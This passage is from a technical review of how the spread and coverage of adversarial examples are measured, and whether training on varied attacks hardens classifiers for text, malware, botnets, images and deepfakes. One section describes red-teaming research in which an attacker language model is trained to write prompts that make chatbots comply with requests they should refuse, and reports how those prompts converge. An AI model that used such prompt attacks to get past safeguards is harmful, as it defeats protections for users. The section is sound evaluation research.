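The thesis must be right about this. Aggressiveness can't be negative, and the standard deviation of n non-negative numbers with mean m is at most m√(n − 1), which it reaches when one number is n × m and the others are zero. With a mean of 0.02 and 1,500 examples, the maximum is 0.02 × √1,499, or about 0.77, so MoEvA2 can't have had a standard deviation of 629.34. The paper also gives AIMED a standard deviation of 0, which would mean that every file had the same aggressiveness.

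A standard deviation 15 times the mean implies that a few extreme files account for most of AIMED's average. If 7 files out of 1,500 had an aggressiveness of about 9,000 and the rest had zero, the mean would be 42 and the standard deviation about 615. The mean therefore gives almost no information about a typical file.

Aggressiveness is a ratio, so it can be extreme even when an attack doesn't move a file unusually far. If a harmless file with nearly the same features is 0.001 units away, moving the malware by 5 units gives an aggressiveness of 5,000. The median would be better for comparing the attacks. AIMED may well move typical files further than PGD does, since its examples tend to appear among harmless files on the plot, but a mean of 42.26 doesn't establish this.

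### Comparing the three cases

The table compares the measures with the protection gained by hardening with unrealistic attacks. The first row is the gain from unrealistic hardening divided by the gain from realistic hardening. The cosine similarities and aggressiveness ratios are averages from the slides by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

| | Text | Botnet | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the realistic attack's gain | 12% to 56% | 100% | 3% or less |
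| Unrealistic examples on the t-SNE plot | Dense patches | Compact islands | Clusters for two attacks, wider scatter for one |
| Cosine similarity | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Realistic aggressiveness divided by unrealistic | 1.04 | 3.24 | 2,817 |

Compact examples gave enough protection in one case, and more scattered ones failed in another, so wider spread does not always give better protection. Narrow spread may still have limited the protection in the text experiment.

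Direction explains the results better than spread does, because it separates malware from the other two cases. But it doesn't explain why hardening worked so much better for botnets than for text, since the averages differ by only 0.01 and the figure for Neris is lower than those for both text datasets. Text ranks above botnets on aggressiveness, even though hardening worked better for botnets. The ratio of 2,817 is also imprecise, because it comes from dividing AIMED's unstable mean by numbers rounded to 0.01 and 0.02.

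The cases also differ in how the researchers hardened the models. The botnet detector trained throughout on new PGD examples that targeted its current weaknesses, while the forest received one batch made for a different model. PGD might have done worse on botnets with a single batch, or better on malware with repeated attacks on the forest itself. The experiments can't separate the effect of the hardening method from the effect of the examples' properties.

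### Choosing measures after seeing the results

With only three cases, a measure can match the outcomes by luck. There are six ways to rank three cases, so a measure unrelated to protection has a one in six chance of ranking them correctly. If researchers tried seven independent measures of this kind, the chance that at least one would get the order right would be 1 − (5/6)⁷, or about 72%.

The researchers left out the measures that gave no meaningful results. Dyrmishi gives loss landscapes as an example, which show how a model's error changes as its inputs or internal weights change. Dyrmishi discloses this selection and adds that the field lacks good tools for understanding how hardened models behave. Because of the selection, direction and aggressiveness are still best treated as hypotheses drawn from these three cases, and testing them requires new cases.

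The conclusions are also limited because the study used only one model per domain. Dyrmishi attributes this mostly to the size of the study and hopes that others will examine each domain in more depth. In 2025, *From Testing to Defenses* added that the features were fixed too, so the findings may not hold for other ways of describing the same traffic or files. This limitation is serious for malware, because the failure may depend on how the detector represents imports.

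Dyrmishi also proposes using a small set of realistic examples to steer a faster attack, so that its changes have a similar direction and aggressiveness. To test whether either property matters, researchers could steer PGD towards AIMED's direction alone, its aggressiveness alone, or both, and retrain the forest each time. If matching the direction made no difference to robust accuracy, the low cosine similarity would not explain why the original PGD examples failed.

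## Which measures come closer to coverage near the decision boundary?

Measuring coverage requires a representation of the target region, such as a set of reference points. Most alternatives to intra-cluster dispersion lack one, so they measure how varied the examples are instead. Some still improve on dispersion because they count the distinct places the examples occupy or take account of the decision boundary.

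### Spread across the boundary and along it

If the chosen layer feeds a final linear map, the boundary between two classes is the flat sheet where w·z + b = 0. Here w is the difference between the two classes' weights, and it points straight across the boundary. An evaluator can therefore split each example's deviation from the centroid, u = z − c, into two parts. With ŵ for w divided by its own length,

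across = (ŵ·u) ŵ

along = u − (ŵ·u) ŵ.

The first part measures how much deeper into the wrong class an example lies than the average example. The second measures its position parallel to the boundary. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the sum of squared distances, Q, equals an "across" total from the first part plus an "along" total from the second.

The toy sets from the section on dispersion show what the split adds. If w = (1,0) and the boundary is the vertical line at −4 on the first axis, every point in sets A and C is on the wrong side. Set A, with one point at each of (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), has a Q of 4, of which 2 is across the boundary and 2 is along it. Set C, with two points at (3,0) and two at (−3,0), has a Q of 36, all of which is across the boundary. Set C's total is nine times set A's, but its examples all lie behind a single point of the boundary,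 at two depths.

Position along the boundary matters because retraining can move different parts of the boundary by different amounts. A slanted line through (4,0) and (−6,10) would put all of set C on the correct side. But ten units up, this line is at x = −6 instead of −4, so the classifier would get more inputs wrong there. Adding more examples behind the same point of the boundary wouldn't have ruled this line out, but an adversarial example at (0,10) would have, since it would still be on the wrong side.

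The across part is easy to compute. It is how far the difference between an example's two class scores is from the average difference, divided by the length of w. Dyrmishi and colleagues don't report the split for their text attacks, so we can't tell from their scores how much of TextFooler's lead came from overshooting the boundary.

The split has limits. The usual software implementation of DistilBERT puts one more layer between the last transformer layer and the class scores, and the boundary is flat only for vectors taken after that layer. For earlier vectors the boundary can curve, so w has to be replaced by the local gradient of the score difference, which varies from point to point. With more than two classes, each pair has its own w. A four-class news classifier has six, although together they span at most three directions.

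The part of the dispersion score measured along the decision boundary also shares two faults with the full score. It includes irrelevant variation, such as differences in review length, and it can be the same for two distant clumps as for an even scatter.

### Coverage of a reference set

Two measures that Naeem and colleagues introduced in 2020 for judging image generators come much closer to coverage. Both start from a set of reference points. Around each one they draw a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference points. Then

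coverage = the share of balls that contain at least one example

density = (number of times an example falls inside a ball) / (k × number of examples).

Coverage is between 0 and 1, but density can exceed 1 because one example can be inside many balls. Copying every example changes neither value, which is an advantage over the sum of distances.

Venkatesh and Steinbach (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Batches*, applied both measures to adversarial images, with k = 5. (They swap the labels for the two sample sizes in their formulas, but their description in words matches the version above.) They wanted to detect attacks, so they used clean training images as reference points. Most of their results use distances between raw pixels. They tested classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), tissue samples (PathMNIST) and abdominal scans (OrganMNIST).

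Density and coverage can move in opposite directions. When Venkatesh and Steinbach applied a simple gradient attack to the tissue images and increased its strength, density rose from 0.83 to 4.56, while coverage peaked early and then fell. The classifier was assigning more and more of the altered images to one class, and the images were clustering in a small part of the clean data. Someone looking only at density might have concluded that the attack was reaching more of the region.

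With a different attack, which searches along the decision boundary, coverage of the clean data fell from 0.14 to 0.004 for digits and from 0.34 to 0.24 for scans, but rose from 0.49 to 0.65 for tissue. Venkatesh and Steinbach could use a change in either direction as a warning sign. The change doesn't show how much of the vulnerable region the attack reached, because the reference points were ordinary images.

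The starting values of 0.14 and 0.34 may look low for unaltered images from the same source as the reference set, but they follow from the sample sizes. Take N reference points and M examples from the same distribution, and rank all the other points by their distance from one reference point. Its ball contains no example only if the k nearest are all reference points. The chance of that is about [N / (N + M)]ᵏ, so

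expected coverage ≈ 1 − [N / (N + M)]ᵏ.

For digits, N is 67,900 and M is 2,100, which gives 1 − 0.97⁵, or 0.14. For scans, the formula gives 0.34. Both match the published values, so these batches covered the reference set as well as any random batch of that size could. (The formula gives 0.23 for tissue, about half the published 0.49, so that figure needs another explanation.)

Sample size would matter just as much in a comparison of attacks. Suppose two attacks draw from the same distribution as 1,000 reference points, but one produces 900 examples and the other 600. With k = 5, their expected coverage is 0.96 and 0.90. Using the same number of examples from each attack removes this difference.

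The choice of k can have a larger effect. If set C is the reference and set A is the examples, then with k = 1 each point in set C has a duplicate as its nearest neighbour, so the balls have a radius of zero and coverage is 0. With k = 2, the next neighbour is 6 units away, every ball contains all of set A, and coverage is 1. Swapping the roles gives a coverage of 0 for both values of k. The measure also counts a distant example as close when the reference points around it are sparse, much as t-SNE does. Using a fixed radius r instead avoids this and gives the definition of coverage used at the start, with the reference points in place of the region.

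In a study of hardening, the reference points should be examples from the attack the defender is worried about, such as TextFooler. An evaluator could also first remove the part of every vector that points across the boundary, so that the result describes positions along it. If set A is the reference and r is 0.5, set C covers none of the four reference points before this projection and two of them afterward. Those two differ from points in set C only in the direction across the boundary.

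### How many distinct places?

When there is no reference set, an evaluator can at least count how many different places the examples occupy. Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score, from 2022, does this without a sharp rule for when two places are different. It starts from a table K of similarities between examples, in which each example has a similarity of 1 with itself. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K / n, which add up to 1, then

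Vendi score = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + … + λₙ ln λₙ)).

The score is n if the n examples have nothing in common and 1 if they are all identical, so it works as an effective number of distinct examples.

A common choice of similarity is exp(−d² / 2h²), where d is the distance between two examples and h is a width the user picks. With h = 1, set A scores about 3.5 and set C scores 2.0, which is the number of places set C occupies. Set B, which contains every point of set A twice, also scores about 3.5. The Vendi score ranks set A above set C, while all three versions of dispersion rank set A below set C.

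The Vendi score is also more sensitive than dispersion to examples collapsing onto a few locations. When 1,000 examples at random locations in 768 dimensions collapsed onto ten locations, the mean distance to the centroid fell by only 5%. With a kernel width of a few units, the Vendi score would fall from about 1,000 to about 10.

But the width can reverse the ranking. With h = 10, set A scores 1.06 and set C scores 1.33, because at that width all the points of set A look nearly identical and the score depends mostly on the distance between set C's two clumps. An evaluator who reports a Vendi score should therefore give it for several widths. Even with a good width, the score does not depend on where the distinct places are, so twenty of them far from anything a realistic attack can reach would count as much as twenty along the boundary.

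The k* distribution, developed by Kotyan and colleagues, measures how groups of points mix. For each point, it ranks the others from nearest to farthest and records the rank of the first one from a different class. Low values mean that the classes are interleaved, and high values mean that they are well separated. An evaluator could group points by attack instead of by class to see whether a fast attack's examples lie among a slow attack's.

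If sets A and C are pooled, the point (3,0) has a k* of 2, because its copy comes first and then (1,0). The point (0,1) has a k* of 4, because the rest of set A comes first. These values are ranks, so moving the two clumps of set C out to (300,0) and (−300,0) would leave the value for (0,1) at 4, while duplicating every point in set A would raise that value to 8. The k* distribution can suggest that two attacks reach separate areas, but it doesn't show how far apart those areas are.

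### Which classes lie across the boundary?

Another way to bring in the boundary is to record which wrong classes are close to an input. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, did this for CIFAR-10 images, working with pixels and avoiding any two-dimensional projection. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that alters the prediction. They then searched for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. Finally, they computed the Shannon entropy of the wrong classes, using the share of the directions that led to each one. (They don't state which logarithm they used. With the natural one, the maximum for nine wrong classes is 2.20.)

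Entropy was higher for an adversarially trained network than for a normally trained one in eight of the ten classes, based on 100 test images, ten from each class. It rose from 1.56 to 1.97 for cats and from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer, but fell from 1.72 to 1.59 for birds and from 1.74 to 1.39 for ships. The average over the classes rose from 1.52 to 1.70, which is a modest change for so few images.

So finding many wrong classes nearby doesn't indicate that a model is weak. The adversarially trained network's boundaries were also further away, and the changes needed to reach them became visible to a person after about 20 directions, compared with more than 50 in the normal network.

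The entropy has the same limitations as Moraffah and Liu's reward for varied runner-up classes. It can't distinguish one stretch of a border from another, and it is always zero for a two-class model, so it would be zero for sets A, B and C.

The distances Paiton and colleagues measured are more relevant to coverage than the entropy is. They also sampled 100 random directions in the span of the directions they had found, and located the boundary along each. As they added directions to the span, the distance to the boundary grew smoothly and more slowly than the number of directions. The boundary near a typical image is therefore a large continuous surface.

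Parts of this surface lie outside the range of valid pixel values. Paiton and colleagues excluded the many sampled directions that reached the boundary only there, keeping at least 40% of the directions for the normal network and 60% for the other. The remaining points could serve as the reference set for a coverage measure, since they lie on the boundary and don't come from the attack being evaluated. This would be harder for text, because a small change to a word's vector usually gives a vector that doesn't correspond to any word.

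### An attack designed to distribute its examples

Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, built an attack whose purpose is to produce a representative set of adversarial examples, and compared it with attacks designed to find one quickly. They used two scores to describe where the examples lie:

Spread = the average distance between two examples

Spacing = (average distance from an example to its nearest neighbour) / Spread.

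By their account, a Spacing near 1 means the examples are spread evenly through the region they occupy, and a value near 0 means they form a few tight clusters. A third score, Margin J, sorts the examples into 20 bins by how strongly the classifier prefers the wrong class, then takes the entropy of the bins, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It measures how much the examples vary in depth, so it is closely related to the across-boundary part of the split and ignores position along the boundary.

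The table gives each score for the toy sets, with the boundary at −4 as before and the deepest possible example at 4.

| Score | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q across the boundary | 2 | 4 | 36 |
| Q along the boundary | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Vendi score, width 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Vendi score, width 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| Spread | 1.61 | 1.38 | 4.00 |
| Spacing | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin J | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

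Like dispersion, Spread ranks set C far above set A, but Spacing reveals the clumps. However, Spacing is sensitive to duplicates. Adding one copy of each point in set B lowers it from 0.88 to 0, although the points still occupy the same four places. Evaluators should therefore remove duplicates before computing Spacing.

The attack, ATLAS, has access to a classifier's outputs but not its inner workings. It uses an image generator, a network that turns a vector into a picture of a chosen class, and searches for vectors whose pictures the classifier mislabels in a particular way, such as stingrays labeled as great white sharks. ATLAS fits a statistical model to the outputs collected so far to predict which vectors will succeed, and corrects the model using its errors on a separate sample. It then divides its search equally between the predicted edge of the adversarial region and the predicted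 interior.

Gibson and colleagues tested it on five image classifiers, two of them adversarially trained, with 20 pairs of true and wrong classes for each. Every attack could query the classifier up to 650 times per pair. The other attacks included NES, which estimates the classifier's gradient from its outputs, and SignHunter, which estimates only whether each coordinate should go up or down.

| Classifier | Examples found (ATLAS / NES / SignHunter) | Spread | Spacing |
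|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 174 / 226 / 255 | 1.94 / 1.14 / 2.99 | 0.63 / 0.58 / 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 / 94 / 257 | 1.51 / 1.18 / 2.92 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 203 / 283 / 307 | 1.88 / 1.24 / 3.00 | 0.57 / 0.52 / 0.24 |
| ImageNet | 86 / 176 / 184 | 3.33 / 2.41 / 2.47 | 0.65 / 0.63 / 0.31 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 115 / 145 / 195 | 3.82 / 2.43 / 3.37 | 0.55 / 0.61 / 0.26 |

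ATLAS found the fewest examples of the three attacks on every classifier, and its Spacing was about twice SignHunter's. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, SignHunter had the largest Spread and the smallest Spacing, the same pattern as set C but in a real experiment. An evaluator who looked only at distances would have concluded that SignHunter had the best coverage. The pattern probably arises because SignHunter moves every coordinate by a fixed amount and then flips smaller and smaller blocks of them, so many of its later attempts differ very little.

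SignHunter's larger number of examples can't explain much of the difference. Adding points to a region brings neighbours closer together, but only slightly in the 32 dimensions used for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Going from 174 to 255 evenly scattered points would shorten the typical distance between neighbours by about 1%.

ATLAS's advantage over NES is less clear. The two have similar Spacing, and NES did better on the adversarially trained ImageNet model. ATLAS had the better Margin J on four of the five classifiers, but the differences were small compared with the variation between class pairs (for example, 0.818 against 0.804 on the standard CIFAR-10 model, with standard deviations of 0.2 or more). Its larger Spread is stronger evidence. Multiplying Spread by Spacing gives a rough average distance to the nearest neighbour, which on MNIST is 1.22 for ATLAS, 0.81 for SignHunter and 0.66 for NES.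 ATLAS has the largest product on all five classifiers.

Random sampling had the highest Spacing, about 0.9, but found only 1 to 19 examples per pair on average. A few random points are nearly always far apart relative to the region they occupy, so Spacing means little without the number of examples.

None of these scores measures coverage of the vulnerable region, which is unknown for a real image classifier. Gibson and colleagues came closer by using three artificial functions in up to 100 dimensions, for which they could define the target region exactly, as 5% of the space. In 100 dimensions, ATLAS's fitted model recognised between 19% and 41% of test points from the region, while the two rival methods recognised at most 15%. This still tests the fitted model's predictions rather than coverage, because the model can recognise many points in the region that have no example nearby.

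Spread and Margin J also conflicted on the artificial functions. On a ten-dimensional function, a version of ATLAS that sampled only the region's edge had a Spread of 0.97, relative to the region's own Spread, and a Margin J of 0.07. A version that sampled only the interior had 0.73 and 0.36. Gibson and colleagues note that points around the edge of a region are further apart on average than points inside it. A high Spread may therefore reflect an attack that stays close to the boundary, and a high Margin J may reflect one that goes well past it. The scores don't show which is better for hardening, and Gibson and colleagues leave training on ATLAS's examples to future work.

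All the distances in the image experiments are between the vectors fed to the generator. They measure how varied the pictures are in the generator's input space, but the classifier could map pictures made from two distant vectors to the same place in its own latent space. Passing the pictures through the classifier and recomputing Spacing at one of its layers would show whether they are spread out there too.

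### Diversity scores for attacks on language models

Researchers who test chatbots often train one language model to write prompts that get another to comply with requests it should refuse. They want varied prompts because a defender learns little from a thousand versions of the same one. They commonly measure variety by the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between pairs of prompts.

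This score is dispersion in another form. If all the vectors are first scaled to length 1, the squared distance between two of them is twice their cosine distance. Putting this into the identity that expresses Q through pairs of examples gives

average cosine distance = Q / (n − 1),

where Q is now the sum of squares for the scaled vectors. Sets A and C both score 1.33, so the measure can't tell four places from two. It also depends on where the origin is, which plain dispersion doesn't. If both sets move ten units to the right, set A scores 0.007 and set C scores 0.

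In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) used the score to track an attacking model during training that rewarded only success. Tava ran the training three times. After each of 24 updates, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 test requests, and Tava measured the distances between prompts for the same request.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
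| Average cosine distance, before and after | 0.221 → 0.143 | 0.228 → 0.137 | 0.235 → 0.143 |
| Requests where the first prompt succeeded | 4% → 73% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 81% |
| Average prompt length, after relative to before | 1.89 | 1.16 | 2.07 |
| Distance retained | 64% | 60% | 62% |
| Distance retained, comparing prompts of similar length | 72% | 67% | 71% |

The prompts became more alike while succeeding far more often, so low diversity doesn't mean an attack is weak. The distance didn't fall steadily, and in two of the runs it first rose well above its starting value.

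Part of the fall in distance between prompts is due to their length. Even before training, long prompts were closer together than short ones, and training made the prompts longer. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the fall was about a fifth smaller. This correction is incomplete because in two of the runs nearly all the later prompts were in the longest group, which had no upper limit. Tava also decided to stop training after seeing some of the results, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

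The vectors came from a separate text encoder, a model trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. This is common for such scores, but it means that the distances are measured in the encoder's latent space rather than in any latent space of the attacked model. Two prompts could exploit the same weakness even if the encoder places them far apart, or different weaknesses even if it places them close together.

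In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) raise the related objection that attacks can be diverse in an embedding without being diverse in style or in the category of harm they lead to. Tava's results offer some support for this. Runs 1 and 3 retained almost the same share of their original distance (64% and 62%), but the most common of seven broad types made up 79% of successful prompts at the end of run 1 and only 32% in run 3. The evidence is limited because Tava assigned the types automatically with the same encoder, and nobody checked the labels by hand.

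Wang and colleagues instead build a grid of 14 harm categories against a list of attack styles, and record which cells contain a successful prompt. The share of filled cells is coverage in the strict sense, since the grid is a stated region and a prompt counts as close to a cell if it falls inside it. They report filling 27.63% more of the grid than earlier methods. However, the grid can only contain kinds of attack that its designers thought of, and one successful prompt fills a cell even if hundreds of different weaknesses fit its description.

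## Does training on more widely spread examples make a model more robust?

Training on a wider variety of adversarial examples can make a model more robust, but the clearest gains are against attacks included in the training. No one yet knows whether a wider spread in the latent space causes any of this gain. Researchers have varied the number of attacks in the training data, measured how far altered versions of one image scatter, and measured distances between whole classes of attacked images. These are different kinds of spread, so a result for one may not hold for another.

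### Training on several attacks

In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) tested how variety in training examples affects five detectors of deepfakes, which are images of faces altered or generated with AI. They used three attacks: PGD, as in the botnet experiment; FGSM (fast gradient sign method), a single-step version of PGD; and FPBA (frequency-based post-train Bayesian attack), which alters both an image's pixels and its patterns of coarse and fine detail.

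Some detectors trained on adversarial images from one attack, made to fool one detector. Others trained on images from all three attacks, images made to fool several detectors, or both. Adversarial images always made up 20% of the training set, and no pixel value could change by more than 9/255 of its range, so detectors with more varied training didn't get more examples or a looser limit on the changes.

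All the detectors trained on the FaceForensics++ dataset. The table gives the share of attacked images that fooled them, both on that dataset and on Celeb-DF, which contains deepfakes made by a different method. "Same design" means the attacker made the images by attacking a detector of the same design as the one under test. The rows for one attack are averages over the three attacks.

| Training | FaceForensics++, same design (%) | FaceForensics++, other design (%) | Celeb-DF, same design (%) | Celeb-DF, other design (%) |
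|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| One attack on one detector | 26.8 | 38.5 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| One attack on several detectors | 26.4 | 21.8 | 54.7 | 52.9 |
| Three attacks on one detector | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| Three attacks on several detectors | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

On FaceForensics++, training on three attacks instead of one cut the attack success rate from 26.8% to 1.1% when the attacker used a detector of the same design as the one under attack. When the attacker used a different design, training on images made to fool several detectors also helped.

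However, the 1.1% figure comes from testing the detectors on the same three attacks they were trained on. Training on one attack already cut that attack's success rate to between 0.1% and 1.4%. The average across all three attacks was much higher only because training had left out the other two. A detector trained on all three could therefore reach 1.1% by learning each attack separately, without becoming any better at resisting new ones.

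Serrano and colleagues also trained detectors on two attacks and tested them on the third, which is a better test of whether variety helps in general. The next table compares these results with training on either attack alone, using averages of their figures for the five detectors. The attacker again used the same detector design and images from FaceForensics++.

| Attack left out of training | No hardening (%) | Trained on one attack (%) | Trained on both (%) |
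|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6 | FGSM: 50.6; FPBA: 52.3 | 29.7 |
| FGSM | 71.7 | PGD: 31.1; FPBA: 32.1 | 29.7 |
| FPBA | 85.8 | PGD: 29.5; FGSM: 43.4 | 35.7 |

Adding a second attack to the training gave much better protection against PGD but made almost no difference against FGSM. Against FPBA, training on PGD alone worked better than training on PGD and FGSM together. Since the total number of adversarial images was fixed, adding FGSM meant removing half of the PGD images, which may have been more useful than the FGSM images that replaced them. Results also varied widely between detectors. PGD fooled one FGSM-trained detector 7.9% of the time and another 72.0% of the time, so a gap of a few percentage points between averages may not mean much.

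The benefits mostly disappeared on Celeb-DF. Serrano and colleagues say the most varied training modestly reduced the success rate there, but their averages are slightly higher than without hardening (57.3% against 53.0%, and 57.0% against 55.8%). They also report relative reductions in success, which sometimes contradict the averages. For example, PGD training raised the average success rate on Celeb-DF from 53.0% to 58.4%, but the reported reduction is 10.3%.

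Averaging relative reductions could produce this contradiction. If the attack success rate falls from 10% to 5% on one detector and rises from 90% to 100% on another, the average relative reduction is about 19%, even though the average success rate rises from 50% to 52.5%. A defender who expects equal numbers of attacks on both detectors should care more about the average success rate.

Another weakness is that all the test images came from attacks on the original, unhardened detectors. Someone attacking a hardened detector directly could look for vulnerabilities that remained after training, so the low success rates on FaceForensics++ probably understate how often such an attacker would succeed.

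### Realism, number and strength

Varied sources also change inputs in different ways, and some of these changes may be more useful for training than others. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate several of these factors by training more than 1,000 Android malware detectors. They used deep neural networks, decision trees and linear support vector machines (SVMs), which have a flat decision boundary in the feature space. They also described each app in two ways. DREBIN is a long list of yes-or-no features, most of which are "no" for any given app, and RAMDA is a much shorter, denser list.

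Their two unrealistic attacks were PGD and JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map attack). Models usually misclassify JSMA's examples with less confidence than PGD's, so JSMA's examples tend to lie less deep in the wrong class. The two realistic attacks were PK-Greedy, which uses full knowledge of the detector, and EvadeDroid, which uses no knowledge of its inner workings. Modifying whole apps would have made training with the realistic attacks too slow, at over 200 seconds per app, so the researchers worked out in advance how each permitted modification would change the features. This reduced the time to about one second.

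Training on realistic examples sometimes gave very narrow protection. For a neural network using DREBIN features, training on PK-Greedy's realistic examples raised robust accuracy by 63.6% against PK-Greedy but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA's unrealistic examples raised it by 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid.

Bostani and colleagues' Android results are compatible with those of Dyrmishi and colleagues, who found that only realistic examples protected their malware detector, although Bostani and colleagues present them as a challenge to that finding. Dyrmishi and colleagues used Windows files and a random forest, and they tested protection only against AIMED, the realistic attack that had supplied the realistic training examples. The Android results show that the finding doesn't hold for every detector, and that testing a hardened model only against the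 attack used in its training can make the protection look broader than it is.

Realistic examples also did less damage to ordinary performance. Bostani and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which falls when a detector misses malware or raises false alarms. For an SVM using RAMDA features, F1 fell from 71.3% to 51.8% after training on PGD but only to 70.9% after training on PK-Greedy. The neural networks' scores hardly fell with any of the attacks. Bostani and colleagues also report that in an earlier paper by Lucas, Pai and colleagues, *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, training on unrealistic attacks gave reasonable protection but significantly reduced ordinary performance.

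Bostani and colleagues varied the share of malware they used to make adversarial examples from 10% to 100%, while keeping the limit on changes at 50 features. More examples often made the neural networks more robust. They also made the SVMs more robust, but considerably reduced their ordinary performance. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, generating four times as many unrealistic examples brought little or no benefit.

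The number of examples can also affect their spread. Altering more malware apps adds new starting points, so the examples may reach new parts of the feature space. Generating many altered versions of the same few apps adds examples but no starting points. Bostani and colleagues didn't compare these two options, so we can't tell from their result whether the extra examples helped because there were more of them or because they were more varied.

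They tested attack strength separately by using half of the malware and raising the limit from 5 changed features to 100. Stronger attacks weren't consistently better for training. By their count, 120 of 240 models hardened with JSMA resisted realistic attacks better than the PGD versions, even though models misclassify PGD examples with more confidence. The SVMs using DREBIN features benefited more from PGD, perhaps because moving a flat boundary far enough requires examples deep in the wrong class.

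Some of the variation may be due to chance. A decision tree hardened with PGD had a robust accuracy of 58.1% with a limit of 50 features, 18.8% with a limit of 55 and 49.2% with a limit of 60. There is no obvious reason why raising the limit by five would reduce accuracy so much more than raising it by ten. Bostani and colleagues fixed the random seeds instead of repeating every experiment, so their results are reproducible but the size of the random variation is unknown.

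### Shared features

Bostani and colleagues think that hardening works when the training examples change the same features as the attack. They plotted how often each feature changed during training against how often it changed during the attack. For a neural network using RAMDA features, training on EvadeDroid gave good protection against both realistic attacks, and the attacks often changed many of the features that were changed in training. Plots for the network trained on JSMA looked similar.

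This agrees with the botnet and malware results of Dyrmishi and colleagues, where protection was good when the two attacks changed the same main feature and poor when they changed different ones. But Bostani and colleagues show plots only for cases where training worked. The obvious comparison is the DREBIN network that trained on PK-Greedy and gained 0.3% against EvadeDroid. If its plot also showed a large overlap, shared features couldn't explain the difference.

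Overlap is also different from spread. An attack could change the right features by the same amount in every app, and training on these tightly grouped changes could still harden the detector. Another attack could scatter its changes across thousands of features that no realistic attack uses. Bostani and colleagues describe hardening as uncovering a model's "blind spots", but they illustrate this with diagrams and don't measure how far apart the examples are or how much of the vulnerable region they cover.

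Bostani and colleagues did use t-SNE, but for a different purpose. Detectors trained on APIGraph, one of their two datasets, were often more accurate and more robust than those trained on the other. Their t-SNE plots showed a clearer gap between malware and harmless apps in APIGraph, which they suggest contributed to the better results. It may have, but t-SNE tends to exaggerate gaps between groups, so distances in the feature space would be better evidence.

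### More dispersion around a single image

In some experiments, adversarial examples became more dispersed as the gap between a model's robustness to attacks on training images and on new images grew. *On Robust Overfitting* (Tian and Mao, 2023) studies this gap in image classifiers that train on fresh PGD examples throughout. These classifiers can resist almost every attack on their training images but still fail on new ones. On CIFAR-10, their error on new images under attack can be as high as 44.19%, while a model trained in the standard way has an error of about 4% on unattacked images.

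Tian and Mao measured what they call local dispersion. They took one image x, added two different small random disturbances ρ and ρ′, and ran PGD from both starting points. If a(x + ρ) is the image that the attack produces from x + ρ, then

local dispersion = average of ‖a(x + ρ) − a(x + ρ′)‖²,

where the average is over many random pairs. Suppose half the starting points end at (1,0) and the other half at (−1,0). Two random results coincide half the time and are 2 units apart otherwise, so the local dispersion is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2.

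Local dispersion is twice the trace of the covariance matrix of the altered images, or 2Q / n. Up to a constant, this is the square of intra-cluster dispersion, but computed over n altered versions of the same image. If an attack moved all versions of each image to a single point, but chose points far apart for different images, the local dispersion would be zero and the intra-cluster dispersion could be very large.

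As training progressed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), local dispersion rose. The average distance between an image and its altered version fell and the angles between the altered versions widened, so PGD was making smaller changes in more varied directions.

To find out whether these examples were harder to learn from, Tian and Mao saved checkpoints of the classifier during training. They used each checkpoint to produce altered training and test images, then trained a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, without further attacks. On CIFAR-10, the new classifiers' error on the altered test images was 3.6% with the 80th checkpoint and 23.89% with the 120th. On CIFAR-100, the error grew from 19% to 48.99% between the same two checkpoints. On both datasets, the rise coincided with a growing gap between the original classifier's robustness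 on training images and on new ones. On MNIST, both this gap and the new classifiers' error stayed small.

Tian and Mao also proved an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on the altered training images and on new altered images. It has the form

gap ≤ (2β / √m) × (√D + ε√d) + a term that doesn't depend on dispersion.

Here D is the average local dispersion, m is the number of training images, d is the number of pixel values in an image, ε is the most any pixel value can change, and β describes how sharply the model's error can vary between nearby images. The limit falls as dispersion falls, as we would expect if similar starting points lead to similar examples in training and testing.

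In the formula, greater dispersion can raise the limit by a factor of at most about 2.4 if β is held fixed. No pixel value can move more than ε from the original, so its variance is at most ε² and D is at most 2dε². The expression √D + ε√d therefore lies between ε√d and about 2.4ε√d. The new classifiers' error on CIFAR-10, however, rose by a factor of 6.6. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it allows a rise that large but doesn't predict it.

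Dispersion may be a symptom of overfitting. If the decision boundary is flat, the shortest path across it runs in the same direction from every nearby point. If the boundary becomes crooked as the classifier memorises its training examples, PGD will cross it in different directions from nearby starting points. Tian and Mao suggest this explanation. If they are right, forcing PGD to produce less dispersed examples might not improve robustness.

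They did change the amount of overfitting by varying weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A stronger penalty reduced both the gap in robustness and the error of the new classifiers. This makes a coincidence less likely, but weight decay affects the whole model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dispersion.

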